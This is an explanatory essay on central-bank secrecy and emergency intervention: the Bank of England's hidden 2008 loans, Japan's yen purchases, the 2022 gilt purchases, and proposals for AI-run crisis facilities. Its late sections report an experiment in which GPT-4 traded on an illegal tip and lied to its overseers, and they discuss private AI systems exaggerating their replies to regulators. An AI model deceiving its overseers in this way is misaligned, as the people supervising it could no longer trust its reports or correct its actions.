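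The combined lending peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October. RBS repaid the last of its loans on 16 December and HBOS on 16 January 2009. The public sector made about £175 million, but the risk had been large. The Treasury promised to cover losses on only 12 percent of the total lending over the life of the loans.

The Bank needed some care and some luck to hide loans of this size. Many banks were already swapping mortgages for Treasury bills under a public scheme, so traders could not tell which bills came from the secret loans. The swaps did not appear on the Bank's weekly balance sheet, and the legal arrangement kept the loans off the public register of secured loans. Plenderleith found it remarkable that neither the market nor the press noticed. But according to Prospect's *Mervyn turns a tidy profit* (2009), people familiar with London's money markets were not surprised when the Bank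 finally announced the loans.

### Who knew, and when

| Person or body | When they learned of the loans |
|---|---|
| The Chancellor, who authorised them | At the time |
| Three of the Bank's 16 non-executive directors | October 2008 |
| The board of Lloyds, which was taking over HBOS | Before its shareholders voted on the takeover in November 2008 |
| The Bank's external auditors | February 2009 |
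| The Bank's audit committee | May 2009 |
| The Bank's other directors, Parliament and the public | 24 November 2009 |

Some members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know about the loans either. The committee cut rates by half a percentage point on 8 October and by another four points over its next five meetings. Plenderleith doubts that the missing information made much difference, since the government announced its plan to put capital into the banks on the day of the first cut.

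When the Treasury takes on a possible liability that must stay confidential, it normally tells the chairs of two committees in private. This time the Chancellor told neither. UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010) reports that the Treasury Committee understood the wish for absolute secrecy, but thought the decision not to tell the chairs relied too heavily on an assumption that notice had to be in writing. The Treasury has since agreed that the Chancellor will brief both chairs orally at the time of any loan it guarantees, and will review with the governor every three months whether to publish.

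Lloyds shareholders had a more direct interest, because they voted on the takeover on 19 November 2008, six days after the Bank's lending to HBOS had peaked at £25.4 billion. Nobody had told them about that lending, and 96 percent of the votes cast were in favour. About 5,800 investors later sued five Lloyds directors for some £385 million. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales's summary, *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (2019), the High Court ruled that the board should have disclosed the Bank's loan in careful terms, along with a £10 billion facility that Lloyds had given HBOS. But the court dismissed the claims, finding that shareholders would have approved the takeover anyway.

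### What the review of 2012 could judge

The Bank finally disclosed the loans partly because the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, was about to publish a report that covered them. In 2012 the Bank's directors asked Ian Plenderleith, one of its former executive directors, to examine how it had handled the loans. He was not a true outsider, but he had unrestricted access to the records and interviewed many of the people involved.

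Plenderleith was later able to reconstruct the Bank's reasons. He tested the decision to lend against three conditions and found that it met them all: the failure of either bank would have threatened the whole system, both banks were broadly solvent, and they had a credible way to repay. He could also explain why the Bank had not relaxed the terms of its public scheme instead. It would have had to announce the new terms and offer them to every bank.

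The reasons are now public, so readers can dispute them. The solvency condition looks the weakest. Plenderleith acknowledges that the two banks could meet it only because the government later gave them capital. The Bank first lent to HBOS before the government had announced that plan, relying on the Lloyds takeover to make HBOS secure. Lloyds later needed public capital too. A critic could say the Bank had lent to an institution that was solvent only if somebody else rescued it.

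Plenderleith thought it "impossible to distinguish" the loans' contribution from that of the government's capital, its guarantees and the Bank's other lending. He still considered it very probable that HBOS would have closed within days without the loans. That is a reasonable inference about a bank with no other source of cash, but predictions of this kind can be wrong. On Saturday 27 September HBOS had warned that it might not open on Monday, but it did open and raised enough money in the market to get through that day and the next.

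### Bloomberg's lawsuit and a fixed date for disclosure

A US court, and then Congress, limited how long the Federal Reserve could keep its loans secret. In spring 2008 the news organisation Bloomberg asked the Fed for details of its recent loans to banks, including the borrowers' names. The Fed refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the borrowers by revealing their distress. A federal appeals court ruled for Bloomberg in March 2010, according to JURIST's *Second Circuit orders Federal Reserve to release lending data to media* (2010).

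Much of the case concerned an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". Chief Judge Jacobs wrote for the court that the exemption did not cover the loan records, because the Federal Reserve had created that information itself by making the loans. The court said that if secrecy was needed to protect banks, Congress would have to provide for it. An association of large banks asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but it declined in March 2011, and the Federal Reserve released the records that month.

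By then Congress had chosen a compromise in the Dodd-Frank Act. The Federal Reserve must publish the borrower, amount, interest rate and collateral for each ordinary loan to a bank about two years after making it. It must publish the same details for emergency lending programmes within a year after each programme ends. It must send congressional committees a justification for any emergency lending within seven days, though it can ask that borrowers' names go only to the committees' leaders.

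Under the American two-year rule, the first loan to HBOS would have become public at the end of 2010, 13 months later than it did. But that deadline does not depend on the central bank's view of when to disclose. The Bank of England considered disclosure in September and October 2009 and both times decided to wait.

### Does disclosure frighten depositors?

The run on Northern Rock is the best evidence that news of emergency support can harm a bank. In March 2008, even a false rumour that HBOS was receiving help from the Bank of England drove HBOS shares down by more than 17 percent, though they recovered to close 7 percent lower.

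Other disclosures did little harm. The press reported Lloyds' £10 billion facility for HBOS in November 2008, during the crisis, and neither bank's share price moved much. The market also reacted calmly when the Bank announced its own loans a year later, but by then the borrowers had repaid them and had large amounts of government capital. That reaction shows that late disclosure was safe, but it is weak evidence of how the market would have reacted to disclosure in October 2008.

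The High Court considered that question for November 2008 and thought Northern Rock was a poor comparison. Investors already knew that HBOS was in difficulty, the news would have come in a controlled announcement instead of a leak, and the Lloyds takeover gave HBOS a clear way out. Experts on both sides put the likely fall in HBOS's share price at no more than 15 percent. The stigma of emergency borrowing therefore seems real, but it depends on whether the news is a surprise and whether depositors can see how the trouble will end. The court's finding weakens the case for total secrecy after the government announced its rescue plan, but not for secrecy in the first week of October.

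### A withheld reason and a missing one

A governor who keeps a reason secret can be made to give it later. In the British case, three directors learned the reasons for the loans within weeks, the auditors within months and the public within about four years. Officials who expect to be questioned later also have a motive to find a defensible reason before they act.

An illegible system has no such explanation that could be released later. If the exchange in the invented case opened its files two years after the pause at 10:41, the pension fund would learn nothing it could not have learned on the first day. A rule like the one in the Dodd-Frank Act would work well for the facts of an AI intervention, such as who borrowed and how much. But in the justification due within seven days, the authority could explain only why it had relied on the system. Waiting would help only if researchers later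 found a way to read the stored model.

An unexplainable system is also a poor substitute for constructive ambiguity. Outsiders may find it as hard to predict as Freixas's lender, but that lender has chosen the odds of rescue and knows them.

Officials do not always have a full set of reasons on file, though. In October 2008, for example, the authorities told Lloyds that it would need £7 billion of new capital if it abandoned the takeover, a figure that shocked its board and helped persuade it to go ahead. The High Court could not discover where the figure came from, and the surviving papers were not enough to reconstruct it. The minutes did not record the details of the board's final discussion, and directors could later recall only the outline of their thinking. The court also found that the board "never squarely faced the issue" of whether to tell shareholders about the Bank's loan, so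 a director who gave a careful reason years later for not telling them would have been making it up.

So the contrast between a governor and a machine is less sharp in practice than in principle, because people forget and later give neater accounts of their motives. But a court can compare an official's explanation with emails, draft papers and the memories of colleagues who may not want to protect the official. The High Court did this with an early Lloyds proposal on capital, which the investors read as an admission that HBOS was worthless. After examining the documents, the judge concluded that Lloyds had only been stating a negotiating position. An exchange that gave a plausible explanation for its neural network's intervention would have no comparable evidence of why the network intervened.

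The court also ruled on the £7 billion without knowing where the figure came from. It asked whether Lloyds could have negotiated a lower figure and whether competent directors could treat the demand as genuine, and it found evidence on both points.

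## Currency and bond purchases: measuring benefit when the decision rule is hidden

Emergency loans to failing banks are too rare for researchers to determine statistically whether they help. Authorities buy and sell currency far more often, and many of them also keep their reasons secret. Researchers can therefore test whether a hidden rule helps on average.

### How buying a currency moves its price

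At an exchange rate of 160, one dollar buys 160 yen, so a higher number means a weaker yen. To strengthen the yen, Japan sells dollars from its reserves and buys yen with them. Nispi Landi (2018) of the Bank of Italy, discussing research on such trades, explained that this can work because investors do not treat assets in different currencies as perfect substitutes. If fewer yen assets are on offer, their price tends to rise. A purchase may also signal what the authorities will do next. Central banks usually sterilise these trades, meaning they offset the effect on the money supply so that monetary policy does not change.

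Currency intervention relies partly on surprise. If traders knew that Japan would buy yen at exactly 160 to the dollar, they could safely bet against the currency until it reached that rate. Japan does not disclose its threshold, so that traders stay careful. Constructive ambiguity in lending has the same purpose.

### What Japan publishes, and when

Japan's finance minister gives the final order to intervene and the Bank of Japan carries it out as agent, according to the Reuters explainer *What would Japan's currency intervention to combat a weak yen look like*. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Japan spent $36.8B in July intervention, data says* (2024) notes that officials usually refuse to confirm a purchase. On 30 July 2026 Japan bought 7.98 trillion yen (about $50 billion), the most it had ever bought in a day. The next morning, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Conducts Forex Intervention* (2026),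 the minister, Satsuki Katayama, said only that the ministry was working "with a sense of vigilance".

Japan's finance ministry publishes its total intervention at the end of each month, without dates. Daily amounts follow about five weeks after the end of the quarter, so the figure for 30 July came out on 9 November. The economist Chih-nan Chen points out that the ministry does not disclose the time of day, the number of trades or the market it used. It sometimes confirms an intervention sooner. On 3 August, Katayama (2026), in *Statement by Ms. KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance, Japan*, confirmed that Japan had bought yen jointly with the US Treasury three days earlier.

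The table groups purchases less than two weeks apart into episodes. Three of the amounts come from the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Foreign Exchange Intervention Operations* (2026) and the ministry's earlier releases for 2024 and 2022. The others come from *The Trend Effect of Foreign Exchange Intervention* (Fatum, Yamamoto and Chen, 2023), China Daily (2024) and Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026).

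| Episode | Yen bought (trillions) |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2022 | 2.84 |
| 21 and 24 October 2022 | 6.35 |
| 29 April and 1 May 2024 | 9.79 |
| 11 and 12 July 2024 | 5.53 |
| 30 April, 4 and 6 May 2026 | 11.73 |
| 30 and 31 July, 3 August 2026 | 15.40 |

Outsiders can estimate the amounts long before the ministry publishes them. Currency trades settle two business days after they are made, and *Estimating the Scale of Japanese Foreign Exchange Intervention* describes how to find a purchase by comparing the Bank of Japan's accounts with money brokers' forecasts. Within a week of the July 2024 purchases, Taipei Times (2024) reported estimates of 3.5 and 2.1 trillion yen, which added up to within about 1 percent of the official total.

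The finance ministry keeps its reasons for choosing a particular day much better hidden, though it could explain them. Atsushi Mimura, the vice finance minister for international affairs, gave only a general test in Jiji Press' *Japan Official Calls Forex Intervention “Ultimate Means”* (2026), saying that intervention suits moves that persist and clearly depart from economic fundamentals. He did not say how large the departure must be or how long it must last. Traders had guessed that the ministry would act at 160 yen per dollar, but in July 2026 it waited until the rate was around 163.

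### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Authorities choose when to intervene, and they do so when the exchange rate is already moving. Suppose the ministry buys yen at 160 per dollar on two occasions, once in the middle of a long fall in the yen and once near the end of one.

| | Rate at purchase | A week later | A week later without the purchase | Before-and-after result | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
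| Fall continues | 160 | 162 | 166 | 2 yen weaker | 4 yen stronger |
| Fall is ending | 160 | 156 | 157 | 4 yen stronger | 1 yen stronger |

A plain comparison makes the more useful purchase look like a failure and the other a triumph. The error can therefore go either way.

The purchases of July 2024 illustrate the second case. The first came just after weak US economic data, which had already begun to strengthen the yen. Surprise therefore may not explain why the first purchase moved the exchange rate by about 4 yen per dollar and the follow-up by only 1.5.

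Daily figures add another error, because Japan often reacts to moves within the day. If the yen weakens by 2 yen per dollar in the morning and a purchase at noon reverses 1.5 of that, the published data show a purchase on a day when the yen fell.

### Thirty-three central banks and three definitions of success

*When is foreign exchange intervention effective* (Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest attempt to deal with these problems. The researchers collected daily records for 1995 to 2011 from 33 central banks, including 23 that did not publish their data. The banks intervened on 19 percent of almost 114,000 trading days. The researchers published only pooled results to protect the banks' confidentiality.

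They treated purchases in the same direction as one episode unless at least ten trading days separated them, and judged each episode by three criteria:

- The event criterion asks whether the rate moved in the intended direction during the episode.
- The smoothing criterion applies only to interventions against the recent trend. It asks whether the rate moved less during the episode and the following five trading days than in the five days before.
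- The stabilisation criterion asks whether the rate stayed within a band of 2 percentage points during the episode and for two weeks afterwards.

A purchase can meet one criterion and fail another. In the first case above, suppose the yen had weakened from 155 to 160 in the week before the purchase and ended the day of the purchase at 160.5. The purchase fails the event criterion because the yen kept falling. It meets the smoothing criterion because the yen fell by 2, to 162, after falling by 5 the week before. If the rate then stays near 162 for another week, the purchase also meets the stabilisation criterion.

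To see how often an exchange rate would meet each criterion without intervention, the researchers created placebo interventions on days when the central bank had not intervened. For a stricter comparison, they matched each real episode with a placebo from the same country, at a time when the currency had recently moved by a similar amount and was similarly far from its long-run average. The gains below are in percentage points.

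| Exchange rate policy | Criterion | Success rate | Placebo rate | Gain | Gain after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free floating | Event | 61.1% | 48.1% | 13.0 | 25.0 |
| Free floating | Smoothing | 88.3% | 40.1% | 48.2 | 32.9 |
| Broad band | Smoothing | 79.1% | 39.6% | 39.5 | 26.7 |
| Broad band | Stabilisation | 34.8% | 49.5% | −14.7 | −0.1 |
| Narrow band | Smoothing | 78.1% | 34.2% | 43.9 | 34.7 |
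| Narrow band | Stabilisation | 84.0% | 76.8% | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Fratzscher and colleagues call currency intervention effective, with success rates above 80 percent by some criteria. But a success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate expected without intervention. Countries that keep their currency in a narrow band succeeded in stabilising it 84 percent of the time, and would have succeeded about 77 percent of the time without intervening.

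The researchers also write that matching gives larger effects, so their simpler comparison may understate the benefit. This is true of the event criterion and narrow-band stabilisation, but matching reduces the gain on smoothing by between a fifth and a third. Central banks tend to step in after unusually fast moves, which often slow down on their own.

Matching can't remove every difference between real and placebo episodes. An official may know something that is not in the data, such as a coming change in interest rates, and time the purchase accordingly. There is also little evidence on the kind of intervention Japan does now. Only 95 episodes came from freely floating currencies, and the central bank sold foreign currency to support its own in just 25 of these.

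The study casts some doubt on the value of silence. Public statements about the currency raised the chance of success on the event criterion by about 9 percentage points in calm markets and 22 in turbulent ones, but lowered the chance of success on the smoothing criterion by 8 points in calm markets. However, officials choose when to speak as well as when to trade. A minister can also warn traders without revealing the rule, as Japan's ministers often do.

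### How long does the effect last?

Fatum and colleagues estimated how the yen would have moved in 2022 without Japan's purchases. They modelled the values of nine currencies against the dollar, using interest rates, expected swings in US share prices and movements common to all the currencies. They treated only the yen as having been subject to intervention. The gap between the yen's actual value and the model's estimate had been widening, but it began to narrow around the dates of the purchases.

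That effect would last longer than most studies find, but the estimate depends on the model's accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that exchange rate models fit real data poorly, so the gap may include other influences. They also assume that interest rates affect every currency equally. The difference between US and local interest rates changed most for Japan, and if the yen is unusually sensitive to that difference, part of the gap is due to interest rates rather than intervention.

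Older studies found weaker effects. *An Analysis of Japanese Foreign Exchange Interventions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that before June 1995 an intervention predicted only that the previous day's move would moderate. Japan then switched to larger, less frequent trades, which succeeded more often. *Effectiveness of Official Daily Foreign Exchange Market Intervention Operations in Japan* found strong evidence of an effect, but only over periods of less than a month. In a poll of economists reported in the Kent Clark Center's *Big in Japan*, 73 percent agreed that large interventions can move exchange rates substantially, and 38 percent agreed that the effect can last beyond a month.

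Authorities may be able to move a currency without buying it. On 23 January 2026 the Japanese and US authorities carried out a rate check, a step in preparing to intervene, but bought nothing. Esaka and Fujii (2026), in *How effective was the Japan-US coordinated rate check*, estimate that it strengthened the yen for seven business days, with about as strong an effect as the 9.79 trillion yen Japan spent in spring 2024. This suggests that much of an intervention's effect comes from what traders expect the authorities to do next.

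The apparent benefit of the summer 2026 purchases depends heavily on when it is measured. The yen was at about 163 per dollar beforehand, reached 152 on 8 September and had weakened to around 158 by early November. That is a gain of about 11 yen in September but only about 5 by November. Neither figure accounts for how the yen would have moved without the purchases.

### The Bank of England's bond purchases of 2022

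The Bank of England announced far more about its emergency purchases of gilts (UK government bonds). After the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022, the yield on 30-year gilts rose 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, three times as much as in any earlier period of similar length. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to hold gilts. As gilt prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down further.

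On 28 September the Bank offered to buy long-dated gilts to give the funds time to strengthen their finances. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the terms. The Bank would buy up to £5 billion a day for 13 working days, or £65 billion in all, and stop on 14 October. It later doubled the daily limit for the last week and added index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation.

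The Bank kept one number secret, the highest price it would accept relative to the market. Staff set this limit before each auction and hid it so that sellers would compete and only those who badly needed cash would use the scheme. The Bank published the results afterwards, so traders could roughly infer the limit.

The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts, less than a third of the original capacity. It stopped on the promised date and had sold everything by 12 January 2023. Bloomberg estimated the profit at £3.5 billion, according to RNA News' *Bloomberg estimates BoE made estimated profit of £3.5bn*.

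Alexander and colleagues, who worked at the Bank, conclude that the purchases stopped the spiral of forced selling and gave the funds the time they needed. This is plausible, since the funds had few other buyers. But trading conditions kept worsening for nearly two weeks after the purchases began. The gap between buying and selling yields on 30-year gilts grew from 0.5 basis points on 22 September to 2.5 on 11 October. This was partly because the Bank was not yet buying index-linked gilts, which made up about 80 percent of what LDI funds and pension schemes sold until 10 October. Dealers bought these bonds and sold ordinary gilts to the Bank, until they could take no more index-linked ones.

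Yields returned to their earlier level soon after the purchases ended, but the government also abandoned most of its tax cuts on 17 October. The recovery in bond prices, and the Bank's profit from it, therefore cannot measure what the purchases achieved.

The scheme also had side effects. The Bank had to postpone the bond sales it had planned as part of monetary policy, but only until 1 November. Moral hazard among the funds may last longer. Regulators responded by requiring LDI funds to be more resilient, and the Bank began planning a way to lend to pension funds and insurers, because borrowers keep the risk on their own bonds.

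Because the Bank had announced its purpose, limit and end date, outsiders could check whether it kept to them. Nobody can do that for Japan's purchase of 30 July 2026. Despite the Bank's openness, the size of the benefit is still a matter of judgement.

### How much can one success tell?

Among freely floating currencies, 58 of the 95 episodes that Fratzscher and colleagues studied met the event criterion, compared with about 46 expected by chance. This is good evidence that the interventions worked on average, but it doesn't show which dozen or so episodes met the criterion because of the intervention.

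Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a ministry's purchases succeed 61 percent of the time and that they do nothing, in which case the rate moves the right way 48 percent of the time. After one success, the chance that the purchases work rises from 50 percent to:

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.48) = 56 percent

Japan's six episodes since 2022 would also be too few to show whether purchases work. On those figures, purchases that work would average 3.7 successes in six attempts, and purchases that do nothing would average 2.9.

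An exchange whose AI system paused trading hundreds of times a year would collect evidence much faster, and the evidence would be more reliable if the system sometimes withheld a pause at random. The exchange would need to publish the date and time of each pause, because researchers cannot match a monthly total like Japan's to price movements. The average effect of the pauses would also describe the system only while its behaviour stayed the same. Japan's shift to larger, rarer trades in 1995 was visible in the data afterwards, but a system retrained every week, like Nasdaq's, could change before it had made enough decisions for researchers to judge it.

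## A central bank AI that would intervene by itself

A central bank facing a run on its largest banks gets one attempt to stop it, so it cannot judge its system over hundreds of uses, as an exchange can with a pause system. If AI systems manage the banks' cash, the central bank may have only minutes to act. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada therefore want central banks to prepare to intervene automatically. They propose a lending scheme that starts when the market crosses a published threshold, and an AI system that would choose the intervention itself and might carry it out without anyone's approval. No central bank is known to have built such an AI system.

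### How a crisis could shrink from days to minutes

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) say that a bank tries to make as much profit as its risk limits allow on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and cares mainly about survival on the remaining day. When a shock arrives, the bank has to decide whether this is that day. It can stay, by keeping its assets or buying what others are selling cheaply, or it can run, by selling risky assets, calling in loans and withdrawing its money from other institutions. The bank may fail if it stays in a real crisis, but if it runs from a false alarm, it sells at a low price needlessly.

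Each bank's sales lower prices for the others, so a bank has more reason to sell if it expects others to sell. Economists call choices that reinforce each other in this way strategic complements. The first bank to sell also gets the best price, so banks have a reason to sell quickly.

AI would leave these incentives in place but let banks act on them faster. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect banks to buy their systems from a few suppliers and train them on similar data, which would lead many systems to the same conclusion at about the same time. If the banks all stay, they absorb the shock before it becomes a crisis, but if they all run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Markets would therefore be calmer most of the time, but crises would be worse.

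When a crisis has taken days to unfold, authorities have often used the time to talk banks out of joining a run. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic. In a faster crisis, an AI system might sell a bank's holdings before the bank's owners could answer a call from the head of the Federal Reserve.

This forecast is more convincing for bonds and shares, which trade electronically, than for ordinary loans, which can take weeks to sell. It also depends on how much authority banks give to AI. Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in 2025 that cash management departments at some banks were starting to use AI extensively. But that October, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees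 No Systemic AI Risk*.

### A published trigger, or a system that chooses

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes both remedies. Under a triggered facility, a central bank automatically lends cash or securities once a market indicator crosses a published threshold. It resembles a circuit breaker, but it lends instead of stopping trade. The rules specify in advance who may borrow, possibly including large non-bank institutions, and what collateral they must provide. They also set a haircut, the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. With a 20 percent haircut, a bank that pledges £100 million of bonds can borrow £80 million.

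A strategic AI facility would need much more preparation. Several authorities would first train a shared model on their confidential data. They would use federated learning, in which each authority trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting network weights, without handing over its records. The model would then monitor the financial system for growing weaknesses. It would also connect directly to the AI systems of banks and funds, and could query them about how they would react to a shock or a new policy.

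In a crisis, the facility would use those links to test possible interventions:

1. It sends each private system the same hypothetical, such as an offer of £20 billion in emergency loans.
2. Each private system replies with what it would buy or sell.
3. The facility adds up the replies, estimates their effect on prices and sends that estimate back.
4. The private systems revise their replies, and the exchange continues until the replies settle.
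5. The facility repeats the test for other interventions and chooses the one with the best result.

Suppose the private systems' first responses total £12 billion of bond sales. After they receive the projected effect of those sales on prices, the total rises to £18 billion and then settles at £20 billion. If the central bank offers £40 billion in loans, the total settles at £7 billion. The facility would choose the larger offer if the extra lending would do society less harm than another £13 billion of panic sales.

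In the 2024 paper, officials managing a crisis would use these simulations to inform their decision. The 2025 version would let the facility carry out its choice, either automatically or with a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Danielsson and Uthemann think that requiring a human "in the loop" to approve each action would be too slow and could even make a crisis more likely. Private systems have more reason to run early if they predict that the central bank cannot respond in time.

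Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has similar doubts about supervising AI agents in general. She said in June that having a person approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Speed also weakens the on-the-loop option. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves point out that people cannot effectively oversee AI that works at machine speed. An official with ten seconds to object might stop an absurdly large loan, but would probably miss one that was wrong for a subtler reason.

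They also expect central banks to buy much of this technology, because commercial models are likely to perform better than those an authority can run itself. A supplier might keep its methods secret even from the central bank. Someone reviewing a decision that nobody can explain could then also be denied some of the information the supplier has.

### A price floor that nobody uses

A promise to intervene can prevent a crisis without the central bank spending anything. Suppose banks A and B each hold bonds that will be worth £100 million once a false alarm has passed. If one bank sells its whole holding, the price falls steadily from 100 to 80, so the bank receives £90 million and loses £10 million. If both sell, the price falls to 60. Each bank has borrowed against its bonds, and its lenders will force it to sell if the price drops below 85.

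The table gives the losses in millions of pounds, with A's first:

| | B stays | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0, 0 | 30, 10 |
| A runs | 10, 30 | 20, 20 |

If B runs while A stays, B's sale takes the price to 80. A's lenders then force it to sell while the price falls from 80 to 60, and A loses £30 million. If both run at once, they receive an average price of 80 and lose £20 million each.

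So each bank should stay if it expects the other to stay, and run if it expects the other to run. Both staying and both running are equilibria, meaning that neither bank can do better by changing its choice alone. A does better to run if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to run, even though both banks would be better off if they both stayed.

Now suppose the central bank publicly promises to buy any quantity of these bonds at 90. The price cannot fall to 85, so the lenders never force a sale:

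| | B stays | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0, 0 | 0, 7.5 |
| A runs | 7.5, 0 | 8.75, 8.75 |

A bank that runs alone sells half its bonds as the price falls from 100 to 90 and the other half at 90, so it loses £7.5 million. A bank that stays loses nothing, whatever the other does. Both banks therefore stay, and the central bank buys no bonds.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that if private AI systems can predict that a central bank will intervene after a certain fall in prices, they have no reason to coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. Central banks already influence short-term interest rates in this way. Because traders know that the central bank can enforce the rate it announces, the bank often does not have to enforce it.

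If the central bank promised to buy at 80 instead of 90, both banks might still run. B's sale could still push the price below the lenders' limit of 85, and A would then lose £20 million by staying and £15 million by running. To choose a useful floor, the central bank would have to know roughly when lenders would force sales.

The AI would also have to be right that the alarm was false. If the bonds were really worth 70, both banks would want to sell everything at 90, and the central bank could pay £180 million for bonds worth £140 million. Lending against the bonds is safer. With a 20 percent haircut on a price of 90, the central bank would lend £72 million against each holding and lose £2 million on each if the banks failed. But the loans would prevent the run only if £72 million was enough to pay off each bank's other lenders.

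### Should banks know the threshold?

Danielsson and Uthemann don't think an automatic facility necessarily needs the constructive ambiguity that central banks have often relied on. In the example, the banks stay because both know about the floor. If the promise prevents the run, nobody uses the facility, which also keeps moral hazard low.

They concede that banks could game a badly designed facility. Suppose a bond has an equal chance of being worth 100 or 70 next year, an average of 85. An owner who can always sell it to the central bank at 90 will end up with either 100 or 90, an average of 95. Banks would then want more of these bonds, and would value the riskiest ones most. The central bank could limit this by excluding risky bonds or lending less against them.

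Transparency therefore works best when a facility stops panics but doesn't cover losses on bad investments. In the earlier example, owners switched to risky lending because rescues would cover the losses from their own choices. In practice it is hard to tell whether a bank is in trouble because of a panic or bad investments, as it was with HBOS and RBS in 2008. To tell them apart, an automatic facility would have to rely on collateral rules written long before the crisis.

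A strategic AI facility can't publish a threshold, because it chooses its response at the time. It might still deter a run if banks trusted it. In the example, if A expects B to run, A still does better by staying if it thinks the facility has more than about a 53 percent chance of holding the price at 90. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that the mere presence of such a system could be stabilising if banks think it competent and credible. A new system with no crisis record and unpredictable choices would struggle to earn that trust. With a published floor, banks need to trust only that the central bank will keep its promise.

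### When banks adapt to the rule

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, holds that people's behaviour depends on the policies they face, so past patterns may not survive a change of policy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, similarly holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control.

Suppose a central bank's AI learns that banks usually start panic selling when their cash falls below 5 percent of deposits, so it begins lending at that point. Banks soon notice and hold less cash because they expect the loans, which is the change in behaviour that Lucas described. Some also let their cash fall to 5 percent deliberately. As Goodhart's law predicts, the AI can then no longer use that figure to tell a bank in trouble from one that wants a cheap loan. Danielsson and Uthemann give the real example of banks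 that had some of the highest reported capital before 2008 but failed because that capital was illusory or too small.

Both facilities are open to this objection. Traders might push a thinly traded price through a published threshold to unlock emergency loans. Officials could respond by using a broader indicator or by requiring the price to stay low for several minutes, though the delay would let a run continue for longer. A published floor should at least avoid the magnet effect of circuit breakers, because a trader who knows that the central bank will buy at 90 can safely wait to sell.

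With a strategic facility, the patterns that banks might exploit would be inside a neural network, so officials would have no list of them to fix. The links to private systems offer a partial defence, since the central bank could ask how banks would react to a new policy instead of assuming that they would behave as before. Danielsson and Uthemann think this would help but do not claim it would overcome the Lucas critique.

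### Can the central bank believe the answers?

A private system might not answer truthfully. Danielsson and Uthemann expect some to reply that a systemic crisis will follow unless the central bank intervenes, as banks already warn in almost every crisis. In the simulated test of the £20 billion offer, a bank that planned to sell £1 billion of bonds might say it would sell £5 billion, hoping for a larger loan. This objection applies only to the strategic facility, because a triggered facility relies on market indicators, which traders can manipulate only by trading.

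Danielsson and Uthemann would put the same test to several private systems and compare the replies, which could expose a system that exaggerates. They would also vary the questions so that a system could not easily prepare its answers. But comparing replies works less well when every bank gains from cheap loans and so has the same reason to exaggerate. Telling the systems to be honest may not be enough either. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was told that insider trading was unacceptable but traded on an illegal tip and lied to its overseers.

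Even a truthful answer from a private system could mislead the central bank. Hall's 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* describes how researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, but an image-recognition network confidently classified it as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices might similarly switch a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell". If so, a private system could truthfully reply that it would keep its bonds at 94.0, but then sell them when the price reached 93.9. The central bank would need to test many nearby prices while the market kept moving.

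### Unreliable when most needed

Danielsson and Uthemann's most serious objection is that authorities are likely to trust AI with harder tasks as it succeeds at easier ones, until it reaches a task it cannot do well. A system might spend years producing good reports and helping with routine lending before it faces its first systemic crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann call this "wrong-way risk" because reliance on the system grows along with the damage its mistakes can do.

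The problem is partly a shortage of examples, since systemic crises are rare and differ from one another. Authorities also try to prevent each crisis from recurring, so the next one tends to begin somewhere they were not monitoring. AI has improved greatly since 2024, and a better model might learn more from past crises, but it still could not look up how politicians, bank executives and its own counterparts will act in a situation that has never occurred.

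A triggered facility avoids some of this difficulty because it lends when its indicator crosses a threshold, without having to assess the crisis. It can still fail if its designers chose the wrong market to monitor or set the threshold too low, and those choices also rest on past crises. But officials can inspect the choices beforehand, and banks know what help to expect. The main advantage of a strategic facility is that it could respond to a crisis its designers had not imagined, although its judgement would be least reliable then.

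Goals can also change in a crisis. A country may decide in a single weekend that protecting depositors is worth breaking a promise to shareholders. During the rescue of Credit Suisse in 2023, Swiss authorities used emergency measures because existing rules obstructed the rescue. In her legal study of past crises, Katharina Pistor found that governments and courts tend to accept suspending the law when it blocks the most effective response.

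A triggered facility would keep following its written goal until someone changed it. This could do harm, but people would know which rule to change. A strategic facility would need a numerical goal that weighed outcomes such as bank failures, losses to taxpayers and the supply of credit. As with Nasdaq's network, people would have to choose those weights before training. A more capable AI could pursue the goal better, but it could not know a decision that ministers would not make until Sunday night.

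Despite these objections, Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably need both facilities. Their case for the triggered facility is stronger because it gives banks the clear promise that removes the run in the payoff table, and it doesn't require anyone to believe a private system's replies. The strategic facility could still run simulations beforehand and recommend better thresholds, without the authority to act on its own.

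### What trading algorithms learn to do

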